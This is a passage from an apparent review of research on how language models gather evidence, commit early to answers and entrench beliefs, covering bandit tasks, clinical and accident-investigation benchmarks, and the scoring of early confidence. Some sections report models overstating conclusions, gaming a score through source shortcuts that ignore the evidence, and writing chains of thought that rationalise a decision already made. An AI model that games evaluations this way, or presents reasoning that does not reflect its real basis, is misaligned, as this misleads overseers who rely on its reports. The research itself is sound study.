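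In a second experiment, the models played ten games in a row without reasoning. They could answer before the last letter, and after each game they learned whether they had been right. Over the ten games their answers got worse and their confidence rose.

### Trying too few options

In the button game, players lose nothing by looking. In many real choices, the same action both gathers information and earns a reward. Psychologists study these choices with "bandit" tasks, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player who tries an unfamiliar machine may give up a better payout now for information that is useful only if there are plays left. In the version used in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), players first make instructed plays, which determine how much they know about each machine, and then get either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine first makes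 more sense with six choices than with one.

Some language models explore very little. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave open models such as OLMo-3.1 32B three options and counted how many they tried. In most versions of the task, the models had tried fewer than two on average after ten turns, whereas a standard algorithm had tried all three by the third turn. The models usually tried more options when the names were plain letters and numbers than when they had meanings. The models may have preferred an option because of its name, but a name is poor evidence about payouts, which they could have tested directly.

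*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tested how well models explore separately from how well they use known information. Reasoning models showed the most promise at using known information, which fits the pattern in the button game.

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested models on a more open-ended game, Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, with the exception of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. People considered both how uncertain a combination was and how many further discoveries a new element might allow, while the older chat models relied mainly on uncertainty.

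Pan and colleagues also found that information about uncertainty and about the model's choice appeared in earlier layers than information about further discoveries, which suggested to them that the models settle on a choice too soon. The order of the layers is indirect evidence, and o1's result suggests that longer reasoning can overcome the problem. Since o1 and GPT-4o are now old, the experiment is weak evidence of whether current models explore enough.

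### Conversations that reveal information gradually

In a conversation, the model gets further evidence from the user. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, gives the example of a 35-year-old with arm pain. The model asks where it hurts most (the hand), whether the fingers change colour in the cold (no), and whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends (yes). It then suggests trigger finger, a condition in which a finger catches as it moves. If the model had suggested this after the first message, it would have been guessing among many possible causes.

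Users often leave out details at first, even when their request is simple. Someone may ask for a dinner menu and only mention a guest's nut allergy two messages later. If the model has already written a full menu, it has to identify the dishes the allergy rules out. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models perform significantly worse when a task unfolds over several messages than when they get equivalent instructions all at once, partly because they make assumptions too early and fail to recover from them.

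Asking more questions is only a partial solution. *InfoGatherer* (2026) compares several methods that let a model question the user before answering. These are the results for GPT-5 nano:

| | Legal: average turns | Legal: success | Medical: average turns | Medical: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoP | 2.6 | 17% | 2.1 | 42% |
| MediQ | 9.4 | 27% | 10.7 | 59% |
| InfoGatherer | 5.9 | 67% | 7.4 | 69% |

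Although the method with the fewest turns did worst, another method outperformed the one with the most turns. InfoGatherer draws on relevant documents and picks the follow-up question it estimates will be most informative. Requiring a model to ask ten questions would therefore miss much of the possible improvement.

### Step-by-step diagnosis

Medical exam questions usually supply all the findings at once, while a physician has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark that requires a model to make these decisions. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the patient's file and reveals a finding only when the tested model requests it. The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the investigation, so a model can't do well on both accuracy and cost by ordering every test.

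The researchers worked with physicians to design MAI-DxO, a system that organises how a model works through a case. It raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. It also cut estimated costs by more than half compared with ordinary models. The ordinary models had therefore spent money on tests that didn't help enough, which suggests that they chose evidence poorly, whether or not they also stopped too early.

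*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, the study in which Kimi K2 Thinking missed a leukaemia, gives clearer evidence of stopping early. It tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each with three rounds that ran from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
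| Share of available information obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |

Because of the drop in the last round, models left many genetic results unread, although these are critical for choosing a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68%, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Models that obtained more of the available information also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that more requests would have raised a given model's score, because a model with better medical knowledge may also be better at choosing what to request. The test also cut models off after too many wrong requests, so requesting freely was risky.

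The researchers blame the same habits that mislead inexperienced physicians, including premature closure and "search satisficing", which means ending a search once a plausible explanation turns up. They have weaker evidence for these habits than for the finding that the models asked for too little. Across 1,008 evaluations of written reasoning from 17 models, they identified errors in only 89, and 91% reached a proposed threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. A model can reason well about the findings it has even if it requested too few.

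Models often failed to correct a first diagnosis that was wrong or incomplete. Of 323 such diagnoses, only 34% had become fully correct by the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight, but Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The last round required a more exact diagnosis, including the genetic subtype, so some models had improved their diagnosis but still weren't precise enough to be fully correct.

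### Accident investigations that may end without a cause

Accident investigators sometimes conclude that they can't determine the cause. A test whose correct answer is always a specific cause would mark this conclusion wrong even when it is the only one the evidence supports. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduces Nautil, a dataset in which "cause undetermined" can be the correct answer. Its 731 cases cover transport and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and internet server failures.

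The model receives a question about the cause, a short brief and usually about four items of evidence. It also sees an index of the rest of the file, whose titles don't reveal the conclusion. Half of the files have 115 items or more. On each turn, the model writes down its current hypotheses and can request up to 12 items. Within 15 turns, it must either close the case and state the cause, or leave it open and explain what is missing.

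For accidents and vehicle defects, the correct decision follows the official report. The server failures had no official reports, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol supplied the answers. GPT-6 Sol later investigated 39 server cases that, by its own answers, it should have closed, but it closed only five. The main results therefore exclude the server cases and use 64 test cases, 23 with an established cause and 41 without.

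In one of the 64, a small aircraft had twice failed to climb. On its third takeoff it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. After the accident, a test of how well the engine's cylinders held pressure found less than 50 pounds per square inch in one cylinder and about 75 in the others. The low pressure could explain a weak engine, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power "for undetermined reasons".

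Three models investigated the case:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, treated the weak cylinder as proof of a serious engine defect and closed the case.
- Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the loss of power and wrote that the reason for the low compression could not be determined. It closed the case anyway.
- Nautil-SFT, a copy of Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers had trained on example investigations, left the case open. It pointed to the unsupervised test and the missing records.

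A reader of Gemini's full answer would learn about the doubt, but an agent or official who acted only on the words "case closed" would have no reason to keep looking for the records.

Across the 64 cases, Gemini named the right cause 84% of the time. It closed all 23 cases with an established cause, but also 17 of the 41 without one. GPT-6 Sol graded Gemini's answers and judged that 91% of them presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers and put the figure at 55%. The rate depends heavily on the grader, but both graders found that Gemini overstated its conclusions in more than half of its answers.

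### A high score without reading the evidence

Bi and colleagues test whether a model closes the right cases, whether its decision depends on the evidence, and whether its answer is accurate and properly qualified. They use all three tests because a model can do well on any one of them for the wrong reason.

The reported score for the decision to close is balanced accuracy, which averages two rates: the share of established-cause cases that the model closes and the share of undetermined cases that it leaves open. A model that left every case open would be right in 41 of the 64 cases (64%), but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

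Even balanced accuracy can mislead. The test includes 23 cases from four transport and chemical-safety boards, 18 of which have an established cause. The other 41 come from US aviation accident and vehicle-defect reports, and only five of those have one. Suppose a program closes every case from the boards and leaves all the others open. It closes 18 of the 23 established-cause cases and leaves open 36 of the 41 undetermined ones:

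balanced accuracy = (18/23 + 36/41) / 2 = 83.0%

The program reads none of the evidence, yet it outperforms Gemini (79.3%) and GPT-6 Sol (81.8%). A model could learn the same shortcut from the style of a file or the type of accident. Knowing that small-aircraft investigations often end without finding a cause is useful background, but it doesn't show what happened to this engine.

One remedy is to calculate balanced accuracy separately for each source and average the results. The shortcut then scores exactly 50%, because it gives the same answer to every case from a source. Gemini scores 77% and GPT-6 Sol 73%, so their answers depend partly on the evidence itself. These averages are uncertain, however, because they depend heavily on the five established-cause cases from the aviation and vehicle reports.

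### Removing the grounds for a conclusion

The test of evidence dependence avoids the shortcut by changing the evidence while keeping the case the same. The researchers take a case that should be closed and remove the items that support the conclusion. They also make a control version by removing the same number of other items from the original case. If a model closes the control but leaves the first version open, its decision depends on the supporting evidence.

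In a case about faulty side air bags, the file contained 5,235 warranty claims for replacement parts, a manufacturer's campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the side air bags disabled. The official finding was that faulty connectors could deactivate the air bags. When two unrelated items were removed from the file, Nautil-SFT closed the case. When the repair campaign and the crash tests were removed instead, it treated the warranty claims as a sign of a possible fault and left the case open. The untrained Qwen model closed this version too, based on the warranty claims alone.

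The control is necessary because a model might leave any shortened file open simply for having less to read. Subtracting one closure rate from the other removes this effect. The table gives the rates for the 23 accident and vehicle cases with an established cause. Nautil-RLVR is Nautil-SFT with additional reinforcement learning.

| | Cases closed, control | Cases closed, grounds removed | Difference |
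|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 87% | −6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% | −7 points |
| Nautil-SFT | 52% | 26% | −26 points |
| Nautil-RLVR | 77% | 61% | −16 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 35% | −48 points |

Gemini still closed 93% of the cases after the researchers removed the grounds for closing them. The difference in closure rates should be read alongside the rates themselves, because a model that closes every case and one that closes none would both score zero.

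With only 23 cases, the differences are imprecise, and Nautil-SFT's true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −9 to −44 points. A removed fact may also still appear elsewhere in the file, or the remaining items may support the same conclusion without it. In 20 cases where the researchers found no sign of repeated facts, including some server cases, Nautil-SFT's difference was −23 points and Gemini's was +7.

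Bi and colleagues argue that knowing when to close a case "does not come with capability". GPT-6 Sol's results count against a strong version of this claim, because it responded to the missing evidence more than any other model without special training for the task. When Claude Sonnet 5 was the grader, only 5% of GPT-6 Sol's answers overstated the evidence. GPT-6 Sol had an advantage, because the "grounds" were the items it had cited when it wrote the example investigations with the official reports in view. It also investigated each version only once. Even so, we can't assume that all advanced models share Gemini's habit of closing cases.

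### What training changed and what it cost

Nautil-SFT was trained on 545 investigations written by GPT-6 Sol, many of which ended without finding a cause. Nautil-RLVR was then trained on cases with a reward of one point for each correct decision to close a case or leave it open, and a penalty of one point for each wrong decision. GPT-6 Sol also graded the answers for the quality figures below.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Nautil-SFT | Nautil-RLVR |
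|---|---|---|---|
| Closes cases with an established cause | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.2% |
| Leaves undetermined cases open | 18.7% | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Names the right cause | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Overstates the evidence | 97% | 35% | 38% |
| Names the right cause without overstating | 3% | 43% | 36% |
| Causal claims supported by evidence it read | 26% | 78% | 76% |
| Addresses alternative explanations | 19% | 38% | 17% |

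The example investigations made the model more careful but hardly any better at finding causes. It also became too cautious, closing fewer than half of the cases it should have. In one such case, an aircraft engine lost power after the pilot switched to the left fuel tank. A test showed that the left tank could feed the engine only when an added valve was off, and investigators had found it on. Gemini correctly closed the case, but Nautil-SFT misread the test and left it open.

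Nautil-SFT also named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open, while Gemini always did. An investigator told only that the evidence is insufficient doesn't know where to look next.

When trained without examples of unfinished cases, the model never left an undetermined case open. Prompting was no substitute for training, since the untrained model still left only 18% of the undetermined cases open when told to keep the same running list of hypotheses as in the examples. A model trained without the list had slightly higher balanced accuracy, though the difference could be due to chance. But its closures fell by only 9 points when the grounds for closing were missing, compared with 26 points for the model trained with the list. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have chosen the model whose decisions depended less on the evidence.

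Reinforcement learning corrected most of the excess caution and brought balanced accuracy to 83.3%, but the model's decisions then depended less on the evidence. The reward for a decision depended only on whether it was right, so a lucky guess scored as well as a well-supported decision. Each turn after the sixth also incurred a penalty. The average investigation shortened from 5.5 turns to 4.6.

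Results on the 20 largest files suggest that reading less made Nautil-RLVR more likely to close a case. When it chose its own evidence, it read only a small part of each file and closed 93% of the cases with an established cause. It closed 61% of them when given the whole file at once, but its answers matched the main cause more often. The two versions also had different instructions and length limits, so the amount of evidence may not explain the whole difference.

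Adding a grader's quality score to the reward did not solve the problem. When every answer earned points for quality, the model learned to avoid closing cases and closed only 17% of those it should have. When only answers with the right decision earned these points, balanced accuracy rose much less than with the simple reward.

It is also unclear how far the training carries over to other kinds of investigation. The researchers tested the models on pipeline and highway accidents, medical cases, software faults and a simulated chemical plant. Both trained models had higher balanced accuracy than the original model across all the cases, but the type of case again largely predicted the right decision. Within any single type, no model was clearly better than chance.

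## Settling on an answer before the reasoning supports it

It is easy to see from an agent's record when it stopped requesting evidence, but harder to tell when a model stopped weighing evidence, because the model may keep writing for pages afterwards.

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, by Gai, Zeng and colleagues, examines whether flawed arguments tend to come from models that had an answer before they began to reason. In one example of a flawed argument, a model was asked in a commonsense quiz what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It wrote in its chain of thought that murder does not prevent people from going to jail and probably causes it, but then answered "go to jail".

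A model can settle on an answer before its reasoning supports it because its internal activity may already favour that answer when it writes its first word. The model then becomes more likely to write sentences that fit the answer. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, since it rewards a right answer whether or not the reasoning led to it.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether to use a tool in *Therefore I am. I Think*. A simple program that reads a model's internal activity could predict the decision, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered this activity to push the decision the other way. This changed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often contained arguments for the new decision rather than against it.

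Models don't always settle on a decision before they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene. With reasoning switched off, the model's internal activity revealed its decision immediately. With reasoning on, the internal activity revealed little more about the decision than the written reasoning did until near the end of that reasoning.

### Asking for the answer early

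Gai and colleagues measure early commitment from a model's outputs alone. They let the model finish reasoning and record its final answer, then cut the chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately, several times. They define the model's confidence at that point as the share of these answers that match the final one, whether or not the final one is correct.

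These two invented trajectories use six cuts instead of eleven:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example A: flat and high | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Invented example B: rising | 10% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

In example A, the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with its full reasoning, while in example B it arrives at its answer as it reasons.

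To summarise a trajectory in one number, the researchers rank its confidence figures from lowest to highest and compare the ranks with the order of the cuts. The result is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. When no two figures are equal,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of cuts. The ranks in example B are 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Two of them are one place out of order, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35), or 0.94. Example A has several ties, which need a longer formula, and its ρ is −0.10. Gai and colleagues call a chain prematurely confident if ρ is below 0.4.

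ρ can be misleading because it depends only on ranks. If the model's confidence rises steadily from 94% to 99%, ρ is 1, even though the model had settled on its answer from the start. ρ can also fall below 0.4 when the model didn't commit early, for example if its confidence fluctuates between 20% and 30% and then jumps to 100% at the last cut. The researchers also tried a score based on the confidence figures themselves. It put 89% to 96% of the chains in the same group as ρ did, though they had tuned its threshold separately for each test.

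### More flaws in committed reasoning

The researchers applied this method to two open models with 32 billion parameters each. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to check every statement in each chain against the question and the earlier statements, and to count the flaws.

| Average flaws per answer | Prematurely confident | Gradually confident |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
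| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (long stories with several clues) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on CSQA, moderate on LSAT and small on the other two. On MuSR, the order of the groups reverses at some other cut-offs for ρ.

The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning, as in the murder question. One would expect this if the reasoning had no influence on the answer. On CSQA, the flaw occurred 0.23 times per answer in the prematurely confident group and 0.09 times in the other.

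The counts depend on the grader, though. With o3-mini as the grader, 40% of the prematurely confident CSQA chains and 16% of the others had at least one flaw. With DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 30% and 20%.

One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. The question was which idea James might not like, given that he thinks of criminal justice as a computer program. The model wrote that James would probably favour a "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but the question was about what James would dislike, so an option he would favour should be rejected. At every cut, at least 92% of the early answers matched the final one, so the model had committed early, but it is much less clear that its reasoning was flawed.

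### When early confidence is proper

A model can reasonably settle on the answer to an easy question before it reasons. If it learned the fact in training, it may have no need to reason, like a beads player who already knows which jar is more likely, and its trajectory will then be flat and high.

Many early commitments seem to be of this kind. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of questions. On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, they could often extract the final answer at the start of the chain, well before a second model could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions, answers extracted at the start were close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

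Larger models also commit to an answer earlier. Gai and colleagues found this in three Qwen3 models and treat it as a sign that the problem grows with size. Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern in the DeepSeek-R1 family and attribute it to the greater knowledge of larger models. Both could be right, since a model that knows more will more often have good reason to answer early and may also be more likely to do so without good reason.

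Among chains that reached the right answer, the prematurely confident ones were more likely to contain a flaw. On CSQA, 10.0% of them did, compared with 4.8% of the others. On GPQA, the figures were 71.4% and 56.8%. This is evidence against the objection that early confidence only means a question was easy. If that were so, the prematurely confident chains should have no more flaws than the others.

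So easy questions may explain much of the pattern, but they can't explain all of it. Counting only correct answers shrank the difference on CSQA from 24 percentage points to 5, and 90% of the correct, prematurely confident chains had no flaws. The groups also appear to be small, since moving the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.50 raised the rate in the prematurely confident group from 7.4% to 12.5%.

A model's answer can be warranted even when its written argument is flawed, because the model's background knowledge may support the answer adequately. In that case, a reader who checks the argument learns nothing about why the model gave that answer.

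Whether an early commitment is justified therefore depends on the basis for it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the right answer, to difficult problems. If a small model solved a problem with the hint but failed without it, its answer depended on the hint, and they classed its reasoning as a shortcut.

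A random shortcut chain had higher early confidence than a random genuine one 78% to 83% of the time in mathematics and 64% to 71% of the time in programming. But the researchers had kept only challenging mathematics problems, which a small model is unlikely to know by heart. Early confidence would be a weaker sign of a shortcut if easy questions were included.

A model can also settle on an answer well before the end of a chain without settling too soon. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied only chains in which reasoning had made a large difference to the model's confidence, and measured that confidence after every sentence. It usually jumped at a single sentence, on average near the middle of the chain. The position of the jump varied by model, from 13–23% of the way through for Gemma 4 26B to 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

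To test which part of the reasoning affected the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers that came before the jump, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first test also removed all the later text, where the model might have corrected the altered numbers. Still, the reasoning before the jump clearly affected the answer. The reasoning after it had little effect, though it often read like careful checking and could easily mislead a reader.

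Other early commitments are wrong. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested one open model 210 times on a question about whether to walk or drive. Driving was the right answer, but the model chose walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Letting it think at length before answering barely helped.

An early mistake does not have to be the model's first idea. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about pictures. In 34% of them, the model had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its reasoning. Yet the right option was slightly ahead on average before any reasoning, and fell behind within the first quarter of the chain, so the early reasoning had led the model to the wrong option.

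### Training against early commitment

A correlation between early commitment and flaws does not show that one causes the other. An ambiguous question, for example, might lead a model both to settle early on a familiar answer and to argue for it badly. A better test is to change the tendency to commit early and see whether the flaws change too, which Gai and colleagues did through training.

Their method adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning. The program cuts each chain at six points and records the share of immediate answers that are correct. It uses the known right answer here, not the model's own final answer as in the flaw study. It then calculates

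penalty = η × (0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀)

where c₀ is the share correct with no reasoning, c₂₀ the share with 20% of it, and so on, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The program subtracts the result from the chain's usual training score.

If the final answers in the two invented examples are right, example A, the flat chain, gets a penalty of 0.01η. Example B gets −0.67η, which is a bonus because the program subtracts the penalty. Example A therefore loses almost nothing, but it misses the bonus. The largest penalty goes to a chain that starts with the right answer and then moves to a wrong one.

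The gains were greatest on a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Countdown, 3-billion-parameter model: accuracy | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| The same: chains with a flaw | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| The same, correct answers only: chains with a flaw | 23.5% | 9.2% |
| Easy Countdown, same model: accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
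| Science questions, 1.7-billion-parameter model: accuracy | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions, 8-billion-parameter model: accuracy | 71.7% | 77.5% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Gai and colleagues report that ordinary training reaches about 30% accuracy on hard Countdown, which would make the largest gain smaller. The gains in competition mathematics come from very few problems. In one contest of 30 problems, a small model given 64 attempts at each solved 13 instead of 11.

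Training also made a 7-billion-parameter model somewhat more likely to acknowledge outside influence. When the researchers added a misleading hint to competition problems, the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint 22% of the time, up from 15%.

These results make it more plausible that early commitment causes flaws, but the penalty does more than discourage early commitment. A chain that ends on a wrong answer can still earn a bonus if it passed through the right one late in the reasoning, and that bonus could improve a model by itself. When the researchers applied the penalty only to chains with correct answers, accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24 points, compared with 42 for the full method. So discouraging early commitment probably accounts for a good part of the gain in accuracy. The researchers do not report the number of flaws for the restricted version.

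The method also gives no bonus for knowing an answer at the start, even when the model has good reason to be confident. A model could in principle get a higher reward by answering badly when the program cuts its reasoning short. Accuracy rose on hard puzzles, which suggests that the models learned something more useful than that, but the penalty could discourage justified confidence on easy questions.

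### Problems with several solutions

Early commitment can also make an answer incomplete. Suppose a model has to list every set of different numbers from 1 to 5 that adds up to 6. It gives 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 and says it is 95% sure that it has finished. Both are right, but it has missed the third set, 1 + 2 + 3.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, tested this by giving number puzzles and school timetables to models that reason briefly and related models that reason at length. The brief reasoners found few of the solutions but remained highly confident. On the timetables, their confidence differed from the share of solutions they found by more than 78 percentage points on average. Longer reasoning reduced this gap by at least 18 points, but the gap was still above 56 points for the open models.

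The researchers' explanation, which they call the "cognitive-rigidity hypothesis", is that a model becomes overconfident when its reasoning narrows too early to a few lines of thought. To look for this narrowing, they measured how widely Qwen3-8B spreads its attention over the preceding text. When the model reasoned at length, its attention was more spread out in the middle layers, as the hypothesis predicts, but less spread out in the deepest layers. The researchers interpret both results as support for the hypothesis.

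Guan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. It comes from one small model, and text length alone could explain some of the difference, because a model can spread its attention more widely over a longer text. The evidence for the behaviour is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Even the models that reasoned at length found few new solutions when told to reconsider, with a discovery rate of about 3% at most.

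Running Qwen3-8B 32 separate times on each problem and combining all the answers worked better. The share of timetable solutions it found rose from 10% to 50%. On the number puzzles, the share rose from 21% to 51%, but more of the listed solutions were wrong.

### Longer reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism called hypothesis lock-in. The first few words of a reasoning chain act as a hypothesis, and each later sentence is more likely to agree with it than to contradict it. As the chain gets longer, it looks more consistent and the model becomes more confident, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

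Suppose a model's first guess is right on 60% of questions and it never changes that guess. If writing more raises its confidence from 70% to 90%, its overconfidence grows from 10 points to 30. The extra sentences all depend on the first guess, so they add no evidence for it.

Hiremath and Hiremath tested the idea with 47 trick questions. One of them was whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly said yes with full confidence, both when it answered directly and when it reasoned briefly. Adding the reported overconfidence to the accuracy gives the model's average confidence at each of four levels of reasoning:

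| | None | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% | 73% | 65% | 74% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Overconfidence | 49 points | 25 points | 34 points | 25 points |

This result is weak evidence for lock-in. Overconfidence was worst with no reasoning and grew only between light and medium reasoning, almost entirely because accuracy fell. The model was nearly certain throughout, so its confidence had little room to rise. Only 42% of responses across the whole study were usable, and models may have given unusable ones more often when they were unsure.

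Hiremath and Hiremath base their claim of drift on another measure, expected calibration error, but their figures for it can't be right. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy on the same answers, but for heavy reasoning they report an error of 1.5 points and a gap of 24.5 points.

Mei and colleagues provide better evidence that longer reasoning can reinforce a mistake. They looked separately at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the extra reasoning made the models surer of their wrong answers.

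Lacombe and colleagues saw a similar effect with data from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. As they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit to 320 tokens, its overconfidence rose from 16% to 36%.

### When more reasoning helps

More reasoning helps most when the model can work out the answer from information it already has. In a counting puzzle or a physics problem, it can check each step and revise its answer if it finds a contradiction. This fits the earlier results from Mei and colleagues, in which longer reasoning improved calibration on science questions but worsened it on short factual ones.

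The answer must also remain open to change. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was about 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2, an old version of the Python programming language. It then noticed that the question was about Python 3 and switched. Instructions can make such corrections less likely. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, the model always chose walking when a fixed format required it to give an action early in its reply.

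How the model uses the extra text also matters. Guan and colleagues got more correct solutions from models that reason briefly by adding "Wait, there may be other solutions." after the first answer. A model that uses the same number of words to defend its first answer is no more likely to find the solutions it missed.

Developers can use the same cutting procedure to see whether further reasoning is worthwhile. The reasoning still matters while the answer keeps changing from one cut to the next, but once the answer stops changing, more text of the same kind is unlikely to help, even if the answer is wrong. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as their program reached 95% confidence in the model's answer, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and generated 68% less text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, they had to lower the threshold to 80% to cut the text by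 half.

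## Reading new evidence to fit an earlier conclusion

An early conclusion does less harm if later evidence can still overturn it. In the beads task, a player who favours the pink jar and gives each green bead half its proper weight can stay almost certain of that jar after drawing equal numbers of green and pink beads. This bias is a separate problem from deciding too early, and it is easy to detect in the beads task because anyone can calculate how much each bead should change the player's confidence. In most investigations nobody can calculate this, so a tester needs a way to detect bias without knowing the right answer or the proper weight of each piece of evidence.

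### The average revision should be zero

Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, once new evidence arrives, already has a reason to be more confident today. A fair reasoner has taken all such reasons into account, so the average of the confidence levels they might reach equals the level they have now:

E[confidence after the evidence | confidence now = p] = p

Here E means the expected value, the average of all possible results weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

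Take a player who has seen one pink bead and is 85% confident in the pink jar. The next bead will be pink with probability 0.745, which raises confidence to 97%, or green with probability 0.255, which lowers it to 50%. The average is

0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.50 = 0.85

Confidence is about three times as likely to rise as to fall, so the direction of the next change is partly predictable. But a fall would be about three times as large as a rise, so the expected change is about zero.

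The biased player breaks the rule because they give a green bead only half weight, so it lowers their confidence only to 70%. Their average confidence after the draw is then 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.70, or about 0.90. An onlooker can predict before the draw that the player's confidence will rise by an average of five percentage points.

If one result of a check would raise confidence in a conclusion, the opposite result has to lower that confidence. Someone who would count both results in favour of the conclusion is not testing it.

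### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a measurement. They record a model's confidence before and after it reasons about each of many questions, then fit a straight line:

change in confidence = M × starting confidence + constant

The score is the slope M, which should be close to zero for a fair reasoner because the starting confidence does not predict the average change. A positive score means high confidence tends to rise further and low confidence to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative score means confidence tends to move back towards the middle.

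The biased player gains about 5.2 points on average from a starting point of 85%. Suppose they are equally biased when they favour the green jar. Their confidence in the pink jar then falls by 5.2 points on average from a starting point of 15%, and

M = (0.052 + 0.052) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.15

The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a tester can apply it to questions of opinion as well as fact. He and colleagues used forecasting questions, posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a research paper. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three prompts. When the models reasoned in a chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of task, model and prompt.

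| | Average score with a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 |
| Opinions on Reddit | 0.103 |

With a score of 0.103, the gap between a claim that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% grows by about six percentage points. The figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long chain.

Telling the models to think critically and consider that they might be wrong barely helped. The average score across all tasks was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 without it. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides worked better, at least in forecasting, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero.

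In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. With a chain of thought, combinations near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, and those near 0.04 did slightly worse. He et al. could not show the same link for paper acceptance decisions, which they suggest are too noisy to serve as right answers.

A model can also get a positive score without reading evidence to fit its earlier conclusion. The average change across many questions is zero only if the starting confidence is well calibrated. A model that starts too cautiously, at 60% when the evidence justifies 80%, will move further from 50% as it reasons well. But the link between positive scores and worse forecasts suggests that initial caution isn't the whole explanation.

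The confidence figures also came from a second model, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and gave its own probability. The score may therefore partly measure how one-sided the text looks to a reader. Because the models received no new facts while they reasoned, the test shows them reasoning themselves further into a position, but not how they treat new evidence.

### Four intrusions during security tests

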